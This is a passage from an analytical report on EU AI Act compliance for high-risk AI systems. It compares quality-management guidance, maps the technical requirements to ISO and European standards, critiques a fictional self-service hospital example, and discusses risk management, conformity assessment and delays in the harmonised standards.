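According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, which shows what the presumption covers. If the credit-scoring firm follows EN 18286, authorities will presume that its QMS complies with the Act, but not that its scores are accurate, because accuracy falls under other standards.

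*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, goes through the October 2025 draft clause by clause. The final text may differ in detail. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the law and protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9001 focuses on customer satisfaction. The provider has to turn each legal requirement into something it can test, and keep the proof. The draft also has clauses on environmental impact and an annex that encourages providers to consult the people a system will affect. Two further annexes match the draft to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, which makes Alcala's comparison much easier for a certified company.

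### Where the pyramid is thin

The Spanish guide is useful for comparison because it goes through all 13 elements. AESIA developed it in a pilot programme with companies and revised it in December 2025. Like the white paper, it isn't binding. The ratings in the middle column show how the pyramid and its skill profiles compare with the draft standard and the Spanish guide.

| Article 17 element | In the pyramid | What the other documents add |
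| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance strategy and changes | Strategy strong, changes thin | Draft standard: planned changes for systems that keep learning |
| Design, development and testing | Strong | AESIA: minimum contents of a test record |
| Choice of standards | Strong, but older than EN 18286 | AESIA: a table matching articles to standards |
| Data management | Strong | Little |
| Risk management | A skill profile, no method | References to separate documents |
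| Monitoring after sale | Thin | Draft standard: thresholds for corrective action |
| Serious incidents | Thin | Draft standard: deadlines and escalation |
| Communication with authorities and others | Almost nothing | AESIA: a channel, format and contact person |
| Records | Strong | AESIA: storage after the system's withdrawal |
| Resources and supply | Skills strong, suppliers missing | Draft standard: supplier selection and checks |
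| Accountability | Strong | AESIA: a suggested person for each element |

The gap on serious incidents is the most urgent because the legal deadlines are short. CMS lists them as two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, ten days after a death and fifteen days in other cases, with a provisional report allowed at first. A provider that hasn't named a responsible person in advance could easily miss the two-day deadline. The Initiative mentions incident reporting several times but gives neither deadlines nor a procedure. It deliberately left incidents and cooperation with authorities out of its overview, which covers only technical duties. That is a fair choice for a paper aimed partly at engineers, but it means the pyramid is not a complete QMS.

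Suppliers are easier to overlook. The credit-scoring firm builds on another company's general-purpose model, so its scores may change if that company updates the model. The draft standard would require the firm to assess such suppliers before choosing them, keep monitoring them and define how it checks what they deliver. The pyramid hardly covers suppliers beyond the decision to build or buy.

The resources section of AESIA's guide borrows heavily from ISO 9001 and lists temperature, lighting and noise as factors for providers to consider, though these will rarely determine whether an AI system is safe. The guide also suggests a chief data officer for risk management in one place and a chief risk officer in another. Despite these faults, it is the better checklist of the two free documents. For a full QMS, a provider should now work from EN 18286, the only one of these documents that brings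 the presumption of conformity, and use the pyramid to divide up the work.

### Does the pyramid work?

The evidence for the pyramid is praise from people who helped develop it. In the white paper, Machado, Jiménez Mérida and colleagues (2025) thank 15 contributors, several of whom also supply its testimonials. Dirk Wacker of the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient writes that the pyramid helps legal, technical and business teams work together. Cecilia Carbonelli of the chipmaker Infineon expects the working groups' results to help her company prepare, but does not report a benefit so far.

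The Initiative claims that the pyramid speeds up compliance but reports no measurements, such as hours saved on documentation or faults caught at a gate. In its closing remarks, it says only that good governance can "potentially" reduce the time needed. It could have timed a few partners' documentation work before and after they adopted the pyramid, although in mid-2025 it was too early to show that the pyramid gets products through the Act's high-risk conformity assessment, since those duties had not started.

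The paper acknowledges that its framework contains no policies beyond the AI Act, and it names data protection and intellectual property among the gaps. It describes the pyramid as modular, so a company can add other laws, and presents its map of the orchestration layer as a first proposal open to criticism. Adding laws this way works when they only create more tasks, but less well when their requirements conflict. For example, the AI Act requires providers to keep logs and look for bias, which can require sensitive personal data, while data protection law requires them to collect as little as possible. Someone has to weigh these requirements against each other for each system, and the pyramid includes no guidance on how to do that.

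appliedAI also says that the pyramid suits companies of all sizes, since a small team can wear all the hats. None of the named contributors comes from a small firm. Most work for large companies such as Zeiss, Infineon, Roche and the energy company EnBW.

A five-person startup could cover the 13 profiles by giving each person two or three, but much of the pyramid's value comes from separating the people who set a rule from those who have to meet it. If the same founder chooses the data threshold, runs the check and wants the release, the gate depends on that founder's self-discipline. AESIA recommends separate teams for development and testing regardless of the provider's size. The integration layer is also less useful in a small firm, because shared tools save work only when many projects use them. The startups in the Institute's 2026 study have only a few use cases each, so they would gain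 little from it.

Article 17 lets providers scale the QMS to the size of their organisation, provided that the level of protection stays the same, and a recital of the Act calls for a simplified version for microenterprises. AESIA's guide predates the 2026 amendment, so a small firm should check the current text to see what relief it can claim. When dividing up the work, it will probably find AESIA's suggestions for small providers, such as making one AI system manager responsible for both data and risk, more useful than three layers. It should also have at least one person who didn't build the system test it before release, even if that means paying an outsider for a few days.

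## Meeting the technical requirements and preparing for conformity assessment

The second half of the Initiative's white paper covers the technical requirements for high-risk systems, article by article. No harmonised European standard existed for any of them in June 2025, so the working groups matched their practices to international standards from ISO and IEC. Once the European standards came out, companies would add whatever was still missing, which the Initiative calls the "delta".

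The table summarizes this mapping. The last column adds European drafts on the same topics, taken from a September 2026 list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website.

| Article | Working practices | ISO/IEC standards in the white paper | European drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, data | Record origins, label consistently, measure quality and bias | 5259 (data quality), 24027 and 12791 (bias) | prEN 18283 (bias) |
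| 12, logging | Work out from the risks which events to log | 24970* | prEN 18229-1 |
| 13, instructions | Describe abilities, limits and correct use | 12792 (transparency), 6254* (explainability) | prEN 18229-2 |
| 14, human oversight | Let staff monitor, overrule and stop the system | 8200 (controllability), 42105* (oversight) | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Choose metrics and thresholds, prepare for faults and attacks | 4213, 24029, 25058, 27090, 29119-11 | prEN 18281 (computer vision), prEN 18282 (cybersecurity) |

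\* Not yet available to the working groups.

The working groups had no standard to consult on logging, so the advice on Article 12 is entirely their own. The mapping also contains errors. For the duty to guard against over-reliance on the AI system, for example, the white paper cites two pages of a data quality standard, a reference probably copied from the table on instructions.

### The hospital example

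The Initiative illustrates the practices with a fictional self-service hospital. Patients register and go through the stages of an examination on their own. Software predicts whether they have cardiovascular disease from details such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Patients stay or go home depending on the prediction, while medical staff supervise and can intervene. The hospital both builds and uses the system, so it is provider and deployer. appliedAI admits that it describes the case "naively", but the example is useful because the consequences of a mistake are easy to see.

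The hospital collects data from its own patients with their consent and licenses more from other hospitals. It registers both in a catalogue, with details such as source, owner and original purpose. At least two people then label the same record, discuss any disagreement, write down what they agreed and relabel until agreement stops improving. Unclear cases go into a "borderline" class, alongside "stay in hospital" and "go home".

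This is good practice, because forcing a choice would make the labels look more certain than they are. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong, so the hospital should also check the labels against what later happened to the patients. The Initiative doesn't explain what happens to a borderline patient once the system is running and the patient must either stay or leave, though the obvious answer is to call a doctor.

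To check that the data are representative, the hospital compares the gender balance in the training data with that of its actual patients and looks for a match of about 95%. This check is too weak. Suppose that women make up half of the training records and half of the patients, a perfect match, and that 100 women and 100 men among the new patients have the disease. All the figures in this table are invented:

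| | Women | Men | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Kept in hospital | 83 | 97 | 180 |
| Sent home by mistake | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Share the software catches (recall) | 83% | 97% | 90% |

The software wrongly sends home almost six times as many women as men. This could happen if most women in the training data were healthy, so that the model had few examples of the disease in women, or if the chosen measurements reveal the disease less well in women. Counting the women and men in the data detects neither problem. The white paper's longer list of practices includes a better check, equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups.

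The same software would also pass the hospital's accuracy test. The hospital measures recall, the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies, and a doctor sets the minimum at 90%. Applying one minimum to all patients together hides the difference between women and men. The minimum is also easy to meet, since software that keeps every patient in hospital has a recall of 100%. The hospital needs a second figure, such as the share of healthy patients the software correctly sends home.

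The hospital logs the confidence of each prediction, the time of each model update and the patients' input data, which show whether new patients differ from those in the training data. To choose what to log, the Initiative recommends listing the situations that could cause harm or substantially change the system, then identifying the records needed to trace them. By that method, the hospital should also record what happens to patients after they go home. Otherwise it may never learn of its worst mistakes, because a patient who falls ill at home may go to another hospital.

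Human oversight has a similar weakness. Staff see the model's confidence on a screen, can change its classification and learn when it may be unreliable. The Initiative also suggests warnings, a stop button, rotating the overseers and not preselecting the software's answer. But if the software wrongly sends a patient home, no alarm goes off, and in a self-service hospital perhaps nobody looks at that patient. A doctor could confirm every discharge, or at least the uncertain ones, though this would take up some of the time the software saves.

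For robustness, the hospital uses anomaly detection to find patients who differ from those in the training data. For cybersecurity, it limits what each user can do in the system. These limits do little against manipulated inputs, one of the AI-specific attacks that Article 15 names. The white paper's general advice, which includes training the model on such inputs, is better on this point.

The documentation consists of a data quality report, short descriptions of the datasets, and instructions for staff on how the model works and when to ignore it. The hospital also uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The Act doesn't require such techniques, as the Initiative notes, but they can help, for instance when a nurse sees that an implausible cholesterol reading determined the result.

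### What the working groups could not settle

The Initiative lists open questions and trade-offs for each article. These are the main ones:

| Article | Open questions | Trade-offs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | How do provider and deployer share responsibility for data quality? How do the rules fit with data protection law? How much data may outside auditors see? | Better data can mean less privacy |
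| 12 | Can a provider get logs from the maker of an underlying model? When is a modification substantial? | More logs mean more cost and administration |
| 13 | How much explanation is enough? | Less technical users need more help; openness can weaken security |
| 14 | How often must someone check the system? Who provides which safeguards? | More oversight makes a system slower and more expensive |
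| 15 | How can a company justify an "appropriate" level? Which of several competing standards applies? | Small improvements can be expensive; security needs limit the choice of model and hosting |

Several of these questions are as much about contracts as engineering. A provider that builds on someone else's model will find it easier to negotiate access to logs before signing a contract than afterwards. The question about "appropriate" levels is more difficult because every threshold in the documentation depends on it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

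### The Practical AI Act website

The nonprofit Institute covers the same requirements for engineers on its Practical AI Act website, which is part of its Bavarian project. The site links common engineering practices to the paragraphs of the Act they support. For example, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* links experiment tracking, which records the settings and results of each training run, to Article 15(3)'s duty to declare accuracy. Engineers can quickly see where existing tools help, but a practice that supports a paragraph may not be enough to fulfil it.

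The site also has working code for a fictional recruitment tool, described in appliedAI Institute for Europe's *AI-Powered HR Assistant*. The tool predicts whether an applicant's current income falls within the salary range for a job, and recruiters use the prediction to filter applications. The Institute says nobody should use it for real hiring. It learns from 2022 US census data, so a European provider would struggle to defend it under Article 10, which requires data to reflect the place where people will use the system. As teaching material, it has one advantage over the hospital example, which is that engineers can run and change the code.

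The Institute's summaries of the law are sometimes inexact. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Data Governance* says that Article 10 requires datasets to be free from bias, but the Act requires providers to look for likely biases and take appropriate measures against them. An older slide deck, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Content break-down for High Risk Requirements on the Use Case level*, says that the Commission will establish metrics for accuracy. Under the legal text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the hospital would still have to justify its own 90% figure.

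The slides also use article numbers from a draft of the Act, so post-market monitoring appears under Article 61 instead of Article 72. Their questions for project teams, such as when staff should stop using the system, are still good.

### Risk management under Article 9

The Initiative left Article 9 out of the white paper because a working group had covered it in 2023. The paper does not cite or summarise that group's results, but it invites readers who need help to contact the authors. On its 2026 service page, *Trustworthy AI*, appliedAI offers to help companies build a risk management system, though little of this work on Article 9 seems to be public.

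The Institute offers only a short page, *Risk Management System*. It explains that risks differ too much between products for software to assess them automatically. The Institute considers the article mostly out of scope for its engineering practices, but notes that many of those practices require knowledge of the risks. This gap is serious because the hospital can't decide what to log or whether 90% recall is enough until it has decided which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable.

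The draft European standard prEN 18228 should help more. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their members for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), published by the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the draft as it stood three months earlier, so details may have changed. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, assesses them against defined criteria, tests the system, reduces the risks and then evaluates the remaining risk. If that risk is unacceptable, the provider may not sell the system. Unlike the medical device standard ISO 14971, the draft also covers fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination.

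The draft also ranks the measures, so a provider should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and rely on information and training only for the risks that remain. Article 9(5) lists the same kinds of measures in the same order and reserves protective measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, so VDE's claim that Article 9 sets no such priority is doubtful.

A safer design for the hospital would let the software admit patients or call a doctor but never send anyone home. Having a doctor confirm each discharge would be a protective measure. The white paper's example relies mostly on screens and training, which are the weaker options.

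### The steps to market

After gathering the evidence, a provider must still complete several formal steps. The Initiative includes them on its map of the orchestration layer but explains few of them.

| Step | What the provider does | What the guidance supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describes the system and proves that it meets the requirements | Practices that produce evidence, and advice on automating the paperwork |
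| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Checks the system itself or has an outside body do so | A final quality gate, but no procedure |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Signs a statement that the system complies and keeps it for ten years | A mention |
| CE marking (Article 48) | Adds the mark, digitally if necessary | A mention |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enters most Annex III systems in an EU database | A mention |
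| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Tracks performance after the sale and reports serious incidents | Detailed lists of what to log and monitor, but no reporting procedure |

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain, starting with the system's purpose, provider and version. Neither the white paper nor the Institute's slides has a chapter on Article 11, but AESIA has published a free guide to the documentation. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) provide free templates for data, models and applications. They tried the application template on a system that monitors safety at construction sites.

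For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring and recruitment, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They check that their quality management system meets Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance, and that development and monitoring match the documentation. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must assess biometric systems unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. The notified body may have to see personal data, which VDE describes as a delicate matter under data protection law.

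AI in products covered by Annex I usually goes through the assessment that the product law already requires. The hospital's software would probably count as a medical device, so an outside body would normally assess it, although the EU has lighter rules for devices that a hospital makes for its own use. As a medical device, it would also have a deadline of August 2028 instead of December 2027. The Initiative's example leaves this out.

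A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so the hospital should describe any regular retraining in advance.

### The bet on early preparation

The Initiative expected harmonised standards to appear from early 2026 and planned to turn its practices into a final checklist by the middle of that year. The standards came later, and in September 2026 EN 18286 on quality management was the only published one on the Luxembourg list for the Act's high-risk duties. Those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts. No second standard appears to have gained the presumption of conformity by early December. The checklist doesn't seem to have come out either. The Initiative's 2026 service page doesn't mention one, and most of the standards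 it was supposed to use were unfinished.

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of public comment to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, the May 2026 drafts on risk management and logging (the latter is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) would be ready around May 2027. Companies would then have about seven months before the Annex III duties begin.

The first versions of the standards may soon be replaced. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the comment stage can skip the final vote, and the comments are then left for the next version. Work on that version starts as soon as the first is published. CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency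 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards are developed.

The ISO mapping is still accurate by topic, since the European drafts cover much the same subjects. But the Initiative expected many of the ISO standards to become part of the harmonised set, and the drafts on the Luxembourg list are separate European documents. Even if these refer to the ISO texts, a company that has followed ISO/IEC 8200 on controllability can't assume that it has met prEN 18229-3. The Initiative is inconsistent about how large the difference will be, promising "minor adjustments" in one place and expecting the harmonised standards to "look different" in another.

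Even the European document numbers have changed. AESIA and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) refers readers to prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but that topic is now in part 3.

The practices may be safer to rely on than the mapping. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), at research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, did a similar exercise in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*. They sorted the Act's duties into 11 groups and assigned checks to each, based on standards, an auditors' manual and research papers. Like the Initiative, they recommend manual override, stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, simulated attacks and backup components. They also check whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The hospital needs this check because its staff use the confidence figure to decide when to step in.

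Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, which confirm that a safeguard exists, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their checks for human oversight are controls, and the Initiative's advice on oversight also lacks tests. A hospital could satisfy both lists without finding out whether its staff notice a wrong "go home" recommendation. It could test this by adding known errors to a training exercise and counting how many the staff catch.

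A company that starts before the standards are final may pay twice, first to build on ISO standards and drafts and then to adapt to the final texts. The 2026 delay strengthens this argument for waiting. But some of the work can't be done at the last minute. A hospital that starts in mid-2027 can't recover logs it never kept, and collecting more data on women with heart disease takes time. Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the CEN-CENELEC committee responsible for the standards, says in the white paper that organisations can do a lot before the standards arrive.

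The Initiative was right to recommend an early start but underestimated how much work would remain. A provider should begin now with risk analysis, data records, logging and error rates for different groups, which it will need under any plausible standard. It can leave the format of its documents and the details of its test procedures until the European texts are final. It shouldn't buy the whole list of ISO standards in the hope that they will be enough.
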